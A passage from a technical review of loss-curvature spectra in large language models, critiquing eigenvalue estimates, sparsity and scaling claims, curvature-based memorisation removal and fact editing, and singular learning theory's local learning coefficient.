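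Even the sign of the group is uncertain. If rounding had moved it from 0.0145 to −0.0145, the estimated share of negative eigenvalues would have risen from 0.00000003% to almost 100%. Podorozhny guards against this with a dead band around zero, counting directions inside it as neither flat nor negative, but for the 70B model such a band would contain nearly the whole spectrum.

Granziol leaves the question of rank open. He notes that for compression it hardly matters whether a direction is exactly flat, but that in theory "quite flat and flat are very different". To distinguish the two, he suggests modelling the rounding error as noise proportional to each entry of the Hessian. Such a model could show the smallest eigenvalue detectable despite rounding, but ten steps would still be too few to detect an eigenvalue that small.

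### Do tiny entries make the Hessian sparse?

Granziol also computed single columns of the Hessian for Pythia-12B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a 5% sample of text for each. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector with a one in a random position and zeros elsewhere returns one column, which has an entry for every parameter.

| Size of entry | Share of the column, Qwen 32B | Share of the column, Pythia-12B |
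|---|---|---|
| Below $10^{-10}$ | 28.8% | 5.9% |
| Below $10^{-9}$ | 87.5% | 37.4% |
| Below $10^{-8}$ | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Below $10^{-7}$ | 99.99% | 100.0% |

Nearly all entries are below machine epsilon, which Granziol takes as evidence that the Hessian is sparse to within machine precision. He adds that it could therefore be banded, with all its nonzero entries close to the diagonal if the parameters are suitably ordered.

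Machine epsilon is the wrong threshold because float32 can store numbers as small as $10^{-38}$, and it stores $10^{-9}$ with the same seven or so significant digits as 1. An entry of $10^{-9}$ is meaningless only if the calculation that produced it had an error of that size. One could estimate the error by comparing entry $j$ of column $i$ with entry $i$ of column $j$, which should be equal because the Hessian is symmetric.

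Summing the loss over a million tokens, instead of averaging it, would also put most of the entries far above machine epsilon.

More importantly, tiny entries can add up to a large eigenvalue. Suppose every entry of a matrix with 32.8 billion rows is $10^{-9}$. Multiplying the matrix by a vector of ones adds up 32.8 billion such entries in each row, so the vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue

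$$32.8 \times 10^9 \times 10^{-9} = 32.8.$$

If the entries instead have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the largest eigenvalue is about $2 \times 10^{-9} \times \sqrt{32.8 \times 10^9} \approx 0.0004$. The two matrices have entries of the same size, but their largest eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 90,000.

Sparsity is also a poor indicator of rank. A matrix whose entries are all $10^{-9}$ has no zero entries, but all its eigenvalues except one are zero. The identity matrix is sparse, with one nonzero entry per column, but has no zero eigenvalues.

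A few columns may not be typical either. Across five random seeds on Pythia-12B, the share of entries below $10^{-9}$ ranged from 50% to 88%. The columns for weights that matter for the steepest directions could have much larger entries, and a few random draws from 12 billion columns would almost certainly miss them.

### Are the large negative eigenvalues real?

In the 70B model, the most negative eigenvalue is 3.8 times as large in magnitude as the largest positive one on WikiText and three times as large on news text. In the training runs that Cai and colleagues measured, negative eigenvalues were at most a tenth as large as the largest positive one. But they studied smaller models and measured the preconditioned Hessian, using the data that the models were being trained on.

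Granziol finds the negative outliers strange because they suggest that a trained model could still lower its loss a great deal by moving in one direction. In the quadratic approximation, a step of length $t$ along the direction with the most negative eigenvalue lowers the loss by about $41{,}000\,t^2$, so a step of 0.0016 would lower it by 0.1. This step is tiny compared with the length of the vector of all 70 billion weights, which is about 5,300 if a typical weight is about 0.02. The approximation may fail over an even shorter distance. Granziol does not report the loss along these directions. Measuring it at a few points, on the same text and on fresh text, would show whether it falls.

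Sampling noise is one possible cause. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020), which Granziol co-wrote, studied the image classifier VGG-16 and found that using 128 images instead of the full data set made the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues much larger and widened the bulk. The Gauss-Newton matrix changed in the same way. In the full Hessian, noise can also create negative eigenvalues that the Hessian averaged over all the data does not have.

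This explanation fits Pythia-12B, whose negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger sample of the Pile. Smaller negative eigenvalues may remain, because 20 Lanczos steps cannot separate eigenvalues below roughly 1% of the largest, in magnitude, from the group near zero.

The simplest noise explanation, a random-matrix model with equally strong noise in every entry, fails for the 70B model. Such noise would give a band of eigenvalues from $-2\sigma$ to $2\sigma$ with a mean square of $\sigma^2$. The mean square of the whole spectrum measured on WikiText, $\sum_i \omega_i \vartheta_i^2$, is only 0.35, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.6 and the band extends to at most about ±1.2. Noise could produce an eigenvalue of −82,222 only if it were concentrated in very few directions, such as those that affect a few rare tokens.

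The results also agree too closely across different texts for independent sampling errors to be a likely cause. The most negative eigenvalues on WikiText and news text differ by only 12%, and Granziol reports similar results on text from the Pile. This suggests a shared cause, either in the model or in the calculation. A general fault in the method seems less likely, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a large peak near zero and no outliers when tested on random tokens. But that test does not rule out numerical errors specific to the 70B model.

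Negative eigenvalues could also appear because the text used for the measurement doesn't match the mix of text used in training. Training lowers the average loss over all the training text, so the average curvature can be positive while the curvature on one kind of text is negative. Suppose 2% of the text has a curvature of −40 along some direction and the rest has a curvature of 1. The average is then $0.98 - 0.80 = 0.18$, but a sample of only the first kind would give −40, however large it was. This could explain why Pythia-12B kept its large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text even as the sample grew.

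Errors in the model's predictions can also produce negative curvature directly. Consider the loss

$$L(\theta, \varphi) = \tfrac12 (2 + \cos\varphi)\,\theta^2,$$

which is zero whenever $\theta = 0$. At $\varphi = 0$, the second derivative with respect to $\varphi$ is $-\tfrac12\theta^2$, while the loss is $\tfrac32\theta^2$. The negative curvature is therefore always a third of the loss in size, and vanishes when the loss does. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicted a relationship of this kind in general. To test it, the study continued training a network with batches of 5 to 250 examples and learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1, so that the runs settled at different losses. The sum of the negative eigenvalues grew linearly with the training loss.

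Text is partly unpredictable, so language models always have some loss. This loss alone need not cause negative curvature, because the remainder averages to zero when the model assigns each token the right probability. Negative curvature would arise on text for which the model's probabilities are systematically wrong. This is plausibly true of the 70B model, which was last trained on R1's outputs, and those differ greatly from encyclopedia and news articles. Of the explanations considered here, this one best fits the similar results on different texts. Running the same test on the Llama model from before DeepSeek's fine-tuning would help to check it.

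Granziol and Juarev also found extremely large negative eigenvalues in the 120B model, and took them as a sign that it had not memorised the WikiText-2 sample. They suggest this may bear on hallucination, because a model can recall text only imperfectly if it has not memorised it. The negative eigenvalues do rule out perfect memorisation, because the Hessian would equal the Gauss-Newton matrix and have no negative eigenvalues if the model predicted every token with certainty. But nobody would expect perfect memorisation, especially with sequences of 64 tokens, which give the model little context. The link to hallucination does not follow, since a model could assign accurate probabilities to text it has never seen.

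They call the plot only indicative because OpenAI has not published the training data and they could not afford to repeat the run with different amounts of text. Their finite-difference step may also have been too small for the precision of the weights, so numerical noise is a more serious concern here than for the 70B model.

### Do larger models have flatter spectra?

Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models need fewer bits per parameter, and base part of the argument on the trace of $H^{1/2}$, the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues. They consider an idealised quantization method that rotates the weights at random and then rounds them one by one, correcting for earlier rounding errors. For $N$ parameters and an acceptable increase $Q$ in the loss, the number of bits per parameter that it needs is at most about

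$$\log_2 \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H^{1/2})}{\sqrt{NQ}},$$

plus a term that hardly changes with $N$. If the trace grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$, this bound falls as models get larger.

Finzi and colleagues estimated spectra for Pythia-70M and found that the density of eigenvalues falls off quickly. From this they conclude that the trace grows sublinearly with model size. But sublinear growth is not enough for the argument. If the trace grew as $N^{0.8}$, a model ten times larger would need about one more bit per parameter.

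A fast-falling density in one model does not show sublinear growth either. The trace is

$$\operatorname{tr}(H^{1/2}) = N \int p(\lambda)\sqrt{\lambda}\,d\lambda,$$

where $p$ is the spectral density. If larger models had the same density, the trace would be exactly proportional to $N$, however quickly $p$ fell off. For sublinear growth, the eigenvalues must become more concentrated near zero as models grow, which requires measurements at several sizes. The team's proof that one random vector gives an accurate trace assumes the opposite, namely that the moments of the spectrum stay the same at every size.

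Negative eigenvalues cause a further problem because they have no real square root. The team added the size of the most negative eigenvalue, $c$, to all the others, which gives an upper bound on the trace. Every eigenvalue near zero then contributes about $\sqrt{c}$. If $c$ were 0.01, the 70 million eigenvalues near zero would contribute about 0.1 each, or 7 million in total, even if their true contribution was zero. Unless $c$ shrinks as models grow, the bound grows in proportion to $N$.

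The square root also makes the trace very sensitive to the poorly resolved part of the spectrum. In the 70B model, the eigenvalues near zero would contribute 8.4 billion to the trace if they were all 0.0145, and 74 million if they were all 0.0000011. The positive outliers on WikiText would contribute only about 2,000. Rounding error could therefore determine almost the entire estimate with ten steps.

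The deeper measurement of the 168-million-parameter model is a better starting point. If $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 2, and neither the exponent nor the largest eigenvalue changes with size, the trace grows as $N^{1-\alpha/2}$. This is slower than $\sqrt{N}$ only if $\alpha$ is above 1. Meterez and colleagues found an exponent of 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix, just below that threshold, and 0.65 for the Hessian. For a model ten times larger, the bound would rise by 0.07 bits using the Gauss-Newton exponent and 0.6 bits using the Hessian exponent.

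The spectrum must fall faster than the power law at some rank beyond ten million, and nobody knows how that part changes with model size, so these figures are not a forecast. Finzi and colleagues have more direct evidence that larger models are easier to compress. When they rounded Pythia models to 4 bits, loss increased less in the larger models, though they had to leave out the 12B model because its quantization failed. Larger models may therefore tolerate rounding better, but the spectra do not yet explain why.

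Granziol and Juarev make a different claim about size, that global measures of curvature become more stable in larger models. Their evidence is that Pythia-1.4B's spectrum changed little over a tenfold range of finite-difference steps, but Pythia-160M kept its outliers over the same range. The test was also milder for the larger model, because a step of a given length along a random direction moves each of its weights only a third as far. They extend the claim to different amounts of text, but describe varying the amount only for the 160M model. The runs on models with 12, 70 and 120 billion parameters cannot settle the question, because they differ in text, sequence length, depth or method of computing the products as well as in size.

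## What do directions of low curvature do in a language model?

Nearly all the eigenvalues measured in the largest language models are close to zero. Each eigenvalue is an average over a text sample, so a direction in weight space with an eigenvalue near zero may do nothing, or it may have a large effect on a few inputs.

### Flat on average or flat for every input

The Fisher matrix of a data set is the average of one matrix per context,

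$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x F_x .$$

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1,000 along some direction in one context in a million and zero in all others. The average curvature is then 0.001. Starting from the minimum, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss in the sensitive context by $\tfrac12 \times 1000 \times 0.1^2 = 5$, which makes the correct token about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. A sample of 100,000 tokens would have a 90% chance of missing the sensitive context, and the measured curvature would then be zero.

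Exactly zero curvature along a direction is more informative in the Fisher matrix than in the Hessian. No $F_x$ has negative eigenvalues, so contributions from different contexts cannot cancel, and the average is zero only if every sampled context contributes zero. In the Hessian, positive curvature in some contexts can cancel negative curvature in others.

### Removing the flat part of the weights

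Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested what flat directions do by deleting them. Earlier studies had found that the loss curves sharply around individual memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that each memorized example has its own steep directions, whereas general mechanisms use the same directions for many examples, so memorization should look flat when curvature is averaged over many examples. They write that the example-specific directions largely cancel, but in the Fisher matrix averaging can only dilute them.

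Their method starts from the K-FAC factors of a weight matrix $W$. Let $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the gradient factor, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ those of the input factor. Then

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

and the component $u_i v_j^\top$ has an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the other $C_{ij}$ to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the team kept 60% of the curvature in the gate and up-projections of the MLPs in layers 23 to 25. They estimated the factors from about 20 million tokens, with labels sampled from the model.

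The deleted components together hold 40% of the total curvature, so not all of them have curvature close to zero. They may still be the vast majority of components. If curvature fell in inverse proportion to rank in a matrix of 45 million weights, the top 31,000 components would hold 60% of the total, and the edit would delete the other 99.9% of components.

The team tested recitation on passages from the training data for which the unedited model, given 64 tokens, could produce the next 48 exactly. They also used historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. For comparison, they tried deleting small singular values of the weight matrices and using BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from examples of memorized text which weights to remove.

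| Edit of OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Delete low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Delete small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Exact recitation is a demanding test because a model that got 93% of tokens right would recite only about 3% of 48-token passages if its errors were independent. In the 7B model, deleting singular values, which uses no curvature, did about as well as the curvature edit, so that result does not show that curvature is needed to find these components. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for deleting singular values.

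The effect on other abilities was uneven:

| Test | Unedited score | Low curvature deleted | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

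In their main comparison, Merullo and colleagues report that the edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original's on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions with a source text, 74% to 86% on recall from memory and 66% to 74% on mathematics. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but did much less damage to arithmetic and recall, so general deterioration cannot explain these losses. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reproduced the original reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

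Facts that appear often in the training text survived editing better than rare ones. Accuracy on the largest cities of countries changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. Dilution predicts this, because a direction used for a rarely needed fact contributes little to the average. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

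Arithmetic is harder to interpret because the model may have memorized individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They chose which layers to edit by testing which edits best suppressed recitation, so the results do not show that low-curvature components throughout the model store memorized text.

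### Why deleting a component is not a small step

Curvature describes the effect of small changes, but the edit sets whole components of the weights to zero. Removing a component can therefore damage the model even if it lies along an exactly flat direction. For example, the two-weight network $f = ab$ outputs 1 at $(a,b) = (2, 0.5)$. The output does not change to first order along $(2, -0.5)$, so the Fisher eigenvalue in that direction is zero. Deleting the weights' component along that direction moves them to about $(0.24, 0.94)$, and the output falls to 0.22.

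Deleting these directions may damage arithmetic because they have high curvature on arithmetic problems but low curvature on most other text, or because the deletion is too large for local curvature to predict its effect. Measuring the Fisher matrix on arithmetic problems alone would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does memorization always lie in the flat directions?

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the experiment in networks small enough for them to compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They trained the image classifier ResNet-20 on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing. When they kept about 45 Fisher eigenvectors in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary pictures was near its maximum, but the network recognized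 fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, so no cutoff separated the two.

The result also depended on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. In another test, the team gave 10% of the ordinary pictures wrong labels. When they computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labelled pictures only, keeping its top eigenvectors across the network preserved the true task and suppressed the false labels. When they included the mislabelled pictures, this separation disappeared across the whole network, though some individual layers still showed it. In the first layer, mislabelled pictures contributed to the steep and flat parts of the spectrum in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones, whereas the noise images contributed mostly to the flat part. What a network has memorized is therefore not always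 concentrated in the flat part.

In small transformers trained on regression problems, deleting low-curvature components from the second block's MLP improved performance on new problems, recovering about half of what the models had lost by overfitting. The same edit to the attention layer worsened performance on both new and memorized problems.

Deleting flat directions can remove useful features as well. Bernstein and colleagues analysed a linear model with $d$ uninformative features of variance 1, fitted to about $n$ examples. A useful feature stands out from the noise only if its variance exceeds

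$$1 + \sqrt{d/n}.$$

With 1,000 uninformative features and 4,000 examples, the threshold is a variance of 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.2 falls below it and mixes with the noise, so removing the directions with small eigenvalues also removes part of that feature. When label errors are rare, the model predicts best if it keeps every direction.

### Writing new facts into flat directions

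In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used low-curvature directions to add information to a model. They computed K-FAC factors on Wikipedia text for five MLP down-projections of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned these matrices on 3,000 question-answer pairs, removing the high-curvature part of each gradient.

In a question-and-answer format, the edited model gave the new answer 80.5% of the time, up from 2.1%. Its GSM8K score rose from 73.5 to 76.0, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 69.5. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 46.8% on the new answers and cut the GSM8K score to 50.0. Moving the weights along directions where the loss on Wikipedia is flat can therefore greatly change a model's answers to particular questions.

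The model could still do arithmetic after this edit, whereas arithmetic got worse when Merullo and colleagues deleted flat components. The two experiments used different models and matrices, and they also changed the weights in different ways. Deletion removes what the existing weights contribute along millions of flat directions at once. Fine-tuning moves the weights only along the directions needed to produce the new answers, and these may have little overlap with the ones that arithmetic uses.

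The experiment suggests that the flat subspace can store new information, but not that it was unused before. None of the five general tests specifically measures recall of rare facts, which Merullo and colleagues found to be the most fragile. The method also preserved general abilities when Ikram and colleagues estimated the curvature from only 100 samples, which is too few to reveal most of the directions that rare facts depend on.

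### More flat directions after quantization

Quantization-aware training provides another test because it changes both a model's spectrum and how well it works. As described earlier, Li and colleagues counted eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 as zero in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The table shows spectra after 80,000 steps and final perplexities for ParetoQ, the best existing training method they tried, and their own method, WinQ. The full-precision model has a perplexity of 9.6.

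| Bits per weight | Largest eigenvalue (magnitude) | Share counted as zero | Perplexity, ParetoQ | Perplexity, WinQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.13 | not given | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 6.24 | 41% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 55% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 63% | 16.9 | 15.3 |

The 1-bit model has the largest share of near-zero eigenvalues but predicts text worst, which suggests that these eigenvalues don't mark spare capacity. The fixed threshold may account for part of the trend. The shares are also rough, because Lanczos cannot resolve such a narrow band. With 100 steps and eigenvalues of similar size on both sides of zero, the resolution limit for the 3-bit model is roughly 0.1, about a hundred times the threshold of 0.001.

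Li and colleagues interpret the flatness as a sign that training has stalled near saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. The transformer layers had similar numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, and the gradient was 0.1% to 1% as long as the weight vector. Neither observation is conclusive. They estimated the spectra from 200,000 tokens, and a small sample can produce spurious negative eigenvalues. The gradient ratio has no natural scale, because multiplying the loss by ten would make the ratio ten times larger.

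WinQ adds noise to the weights during training and occasionally moves them part of the way towards their rounded values. Moving the 2-bit model's weights 40% of the way raised the largest eigenvalue from 1.64 to 3.09 and cut the share of eigenvalues near zero by 21%. Across the settings tested, such moves changed the loss by at most 3%. The estimated share of flat directions can therefore change substantially while the quantized model's performance barely changes.

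At 1 and 2 bits, ParetoQ took 1.5 to 4 times as many steps as WinQ to reach the same loss. This fits the saddle-point explanation, but bringing the weights closer to their rounded values may also help for other reasons.

### The Fisher matrix of a hidden state

Some recent papers report a very low "effective rank" for a different Fisher matrix, which describes changes to a hidden state, the vector that a layer passes on at one position. If $K$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to that vector, the matrix is

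$$F_h = K^\top S K .$$

The Fisher matrix with respect to a hidden state has the same form as the parameter Fisher matrix, $J^\top S J$, but for GPT-2 Small it has only 768 rows, compared with about 124 million. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to find changes to hidden states that alter one aspect of a model's output with little effect on the rest.

An exact computation of the matrix for GPT-2 Small showed that the eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. The median effective rank was between 2% and 17% of the 768 directions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 directions, or about eight. The calculation for these larger models kept only 50 directions, so the effective rank could not have exceeded 50.

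An effective rank depends on where the count fades out. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* defines the effective dimension of its output Fisher matrix as

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha},$$

where the damping $\alpha$ sets the size at which an eigenvalue counts as half a direction. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank between ranks 2 and 80. If 768 eigenvalues followed $\lambda_i = 1/i$ throughout, the effective dimension would be 43 with $\alpha = 0.1$, 216 with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 570 with $\alpha = 0.001$.

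Even with a fixed damping, the result is not a count of free parameters. It counts directions of one hidden vector in one context, and other contexts can be sensitive to other directions. Consider a down-projection in GPT-2 Small, which has 2.36 million weights and adds its output to the hidden state. Leaving aside effects through other positions, one context with input $a$ contributes

$$aa^\top \otimes F_h$$

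to the Fisher block of that matrix. If $F_h$ has rank 15, this contribution also has rank 15. Ranks can add up across contexts, so about 157,000 sufficiently varied contexts could give every direction in the matrix some curvature. A model can thus be insensitive to most changes of each hidden state and still have no redundant weights in that matrix.

### When is a flat direction unused?

The spectrum may have no natural boundary between used and unused directions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) computed every Hessian eigenvalue of recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters. After the few largest, the eigenvalues declined smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so the size of the flat subspace depended on the chosen threshold.

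If the average Fisher curvature along a direction over $N$ contexts is $\epsilon$, the curvature in any one of them is at most $N\epsilon$. With 10 million contexts and an eigenvalue of $10^{-6}$, a single context could still have a curvature of 10. Guaranteeing a curvature below 0.01 in every sampled context would require an eigenvalue below $10^{-9}$, and contexts outside the sample could still be more sensitive.

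A flat direction can be called redundant when a symmetry of the network explains the flatness, as with the value and output matrices of an attention head. The weights can then move along a curve without changing any prediction on any text. The weights are still in use, though, and deleting their component along the flat direction can change the output, as in the two-weight example. If no symmetry explains it, a near-zero eigenvalue shows only that small steps in that direction have little effect on average. The deletion experiments suggest that many of these directions are rarely needed rather than unused.

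## What does a measured spectrum imply for the local learning coefficient?

Deleting flat directions is one way to find out whether a network uses them. Singular learning theory offers another, which is to measure the volume of low-loss parameters near a solution. The theory's main quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), is the rate at which this volume shrinks as the permitted loss falls.

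Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for singular models, which break the common statistical assumption that a model is regular. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if different parameters always produce different predictions and the Fisher matrix never has a zero eigenvalue. Transformers fail both conditions because of the symmetries described earlier.

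### How the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks

Let $K(u)$ be the increase in loss after a displacement $u$ from a local minimum, and $V(\epsilon)$ the volume of nearby displacements with $K(u) < \epsilon$. With one parameter, this volume is a length. The length is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ if $K = u^2$ and $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ if $K = u^4$, which shrinks more slowly as $\epsilon$ decreases. If the parameter has no effect on the loss, the length does not shrink. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the loss is close to quadratic in every direction, so the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$.

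Watanabe found the law that also holds for singular models:

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC and $m$, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. Halving the permitted loss divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$, so it takes about $\lambda$ more bits to specify parameters that meet the new limit. A regular model has $\lambda = d/2$ because each of its $d$ directions is quadratic and contributes 1/2. A quartic direction contributes 1/4 and an unused one contributes 0.

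The contributions add up only if the loss is a sum of separate terms. According to Shirodkar, where flat sets cross, the smallest contribution counts instead:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Half the rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $u^2 + v^4$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| $u^2$, with $v$ unused | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $u^2 v^2$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| $u^2 v^4$ | 1/4 | 0 |

In Bayesian statistics, the LLC sets the price of complexity. With $n$ training examples and average training loss $L_n$, the posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral of $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ times the prior over that region. Displacements that raise the loss by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. Around a minimum $w^*$, the integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\,V(1/n)$, and $V(1/n)$ is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ when $m = 1$. The negative logarithm of the integral is called the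 free energy. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the full formula:

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1).$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. With few examples, a region with a higher loss can be the most probable if its LLC is low enough.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact LLCs for an autoencoder with 18 parameters that compresses six inputs into two dimensions. One solution arranges all six inputs as a hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so one of the 18 parameters is free and the LLC is 17/2, or 8.5. Another solution represents only five inputs, as a pentagon, which frees three more parameters and lowers the LLC to 7. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.0206. If the losses are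 negative log-likelihoods, the first two terms of the formula favour the pentagon up to about 445 examples and the hexagon beyond that.

### What the rank of the Hessian can show

At a local minimum, the LLC is at least half the rank of the Hessian. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved this for analytic losses, which locally equal their Taylor series. Near the minimum, a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into

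$$K = \lVert a \rVert^2 + R(b),$$

where $a$ has one coordinate for each of the $r$ positive eigenvalues. The remainder $R$ is never negative and has no quadratic part. Without $R$, the volume would shrink as $\epsilon^{r/2}$. Adding $R$ can only raise the loss and reduce the volume, so $\lambda \ge r/2$. The change of coordinates does not affect $\lambda$, because it stretches small volumes by bounded factors.

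The same split gives an upper bound. $R$ has no cubic part either, since a cubic term changes sign and would make $R$ negative somewhere. The loss therefore rises at most quartically along the other $d - r$ coordinates, which contribute at most 1/4 each:

$$\frac{r}{2} \le \lambda \le \frac{d+r}{4}.$$

A 2024 post, *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, proves an upper bound of this kind, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) derives the bound $(d+r)/4$.

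One of Muta and Imaizumi's examples is a linear network of two matrices with 26 weights in total. Three settings of the weights compute the same function, but their LLCs are 7, 10.5 and 7. At the first two, the LLC is half the rank. At the third, the rank is 12, so the bound gives 6, and higher-order terms account for the remaining 1.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) proves, for parts of a network, that the LLC equals half the rank of the derivative of the predictions if that rank is the same at all nearby parameters. They also show that the rank at a single point is not enough, using the loss $(y + x^2)^2$, which has an LLC of 1/2. Freezing $y$ at zero leaves $x^4$, whose LLC is 1/4 although its Hessian at the minimum has rank zero. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*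 proves that the LLC is half the rank for all but an exceptional set of functions. Trained networks might belong to that set, since singular learning theory predicts a bias towards solutions with low LLCs.

For the 168-million-parameter transformer described earlier, these bounds leave a wide range. Suppose we measure the loss by the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues do. The checkpoint is then an exact minimum, and its Hessian is the Fisher matrix. Meterez and colleagues resolved about ten million positive eigenvalues of this matrix, so the LLC is at least 5 million. The symmetries of the value and output matrices leave the loss unchanged along 786,432 directions, so the LLC is at most 83.6 million. Resolving more of the tail could raise the lower bound but could not lower the upper one.

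### What an estimator returns at finite temperature

Researchers instead estimate the LLC by sampling. Lau and colleagues draw parameters $w$ near the trained ones, $w^*$, with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tau L_n(w) - \frac{\lVert w - w^* \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

and use the estimate

$$\hat\lambda = \tau\left(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The inverse temperature $\tau$, which is standardly set to $n/\log n$, controls how strongly the draws favour low loss, and the prior radius $\rho$ keeps them near $w^*$. If the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$ in the region that the draws reach, the excess loss has a density proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-\tau\epsilon}$. The mean excess loss is then $\lambda/\tau$, so multiplying it by $\tau$ gives $\lambda$.

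On a quadratic loss, we can work out the result exactly. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, the loss is $\tfrac12\mu u^2$ and the draws follow a normal distribution with variance

$$\frac{1}{\tau\mu + 1/\rho^2} = \frac{\rho^2}{1 + s\mu}, \qquad s = \tau\rho^2.$$

Multiplying the average loss by $\tau$ and summing over directions gives

$$\hat\lambda(s) = \frac12 \sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1 + s\mu_i}.$$

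A direction with curvature well above $1/s$ contributes almost 1/2, one with curvature at $1/s$ contributes 1/4, and one with curvature far below $1/s$ contributes almost nothing. Ji and colleagues point out that twice the sum of these contributions is what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters. As $s$ goes to infinity, the estimate approaches half the rank.

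Take five directions with eigenvalues $1$, $10^{-2}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-6}$ and $0$:

| $s$ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| $10$ | 0.50 |
| $10^3$ | 1.00 |
| $10^5$ | 1.50 |
| $10^7$ | 1.95 |
| no limit | 2 |

Four directions are curved, so the LLC is 2. At $s = 10^3$, the formula gives 1, half the correct value, even with no sampling error. The estimate looks like a whole number of directions at each step only because the eigenvalues are a hundredfold apart and $s$ lies midway between two of them.

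### A power-law spectrum has no plateau

If the eigenvalues fell into two groups, say above 0.01 and below $10^{-9}$, the estimate would hardly change between $s = 10^4$ and $s = 10^6$, and this plateau would show the size of the first group. A power law $\mu_i = \mu_1 i^{-\alpha}$ has no such gap. The number of eigenvalues above $1/s$ is $(s\mu_1)^{1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha > 1$, replacing the sum by an integral gives

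$$\hat\lambda(s) \approx \frac{\pi/\alpha}{2\sin(\pi/\alpha)}\,(s\mu_1)^{1/\alpha},$$

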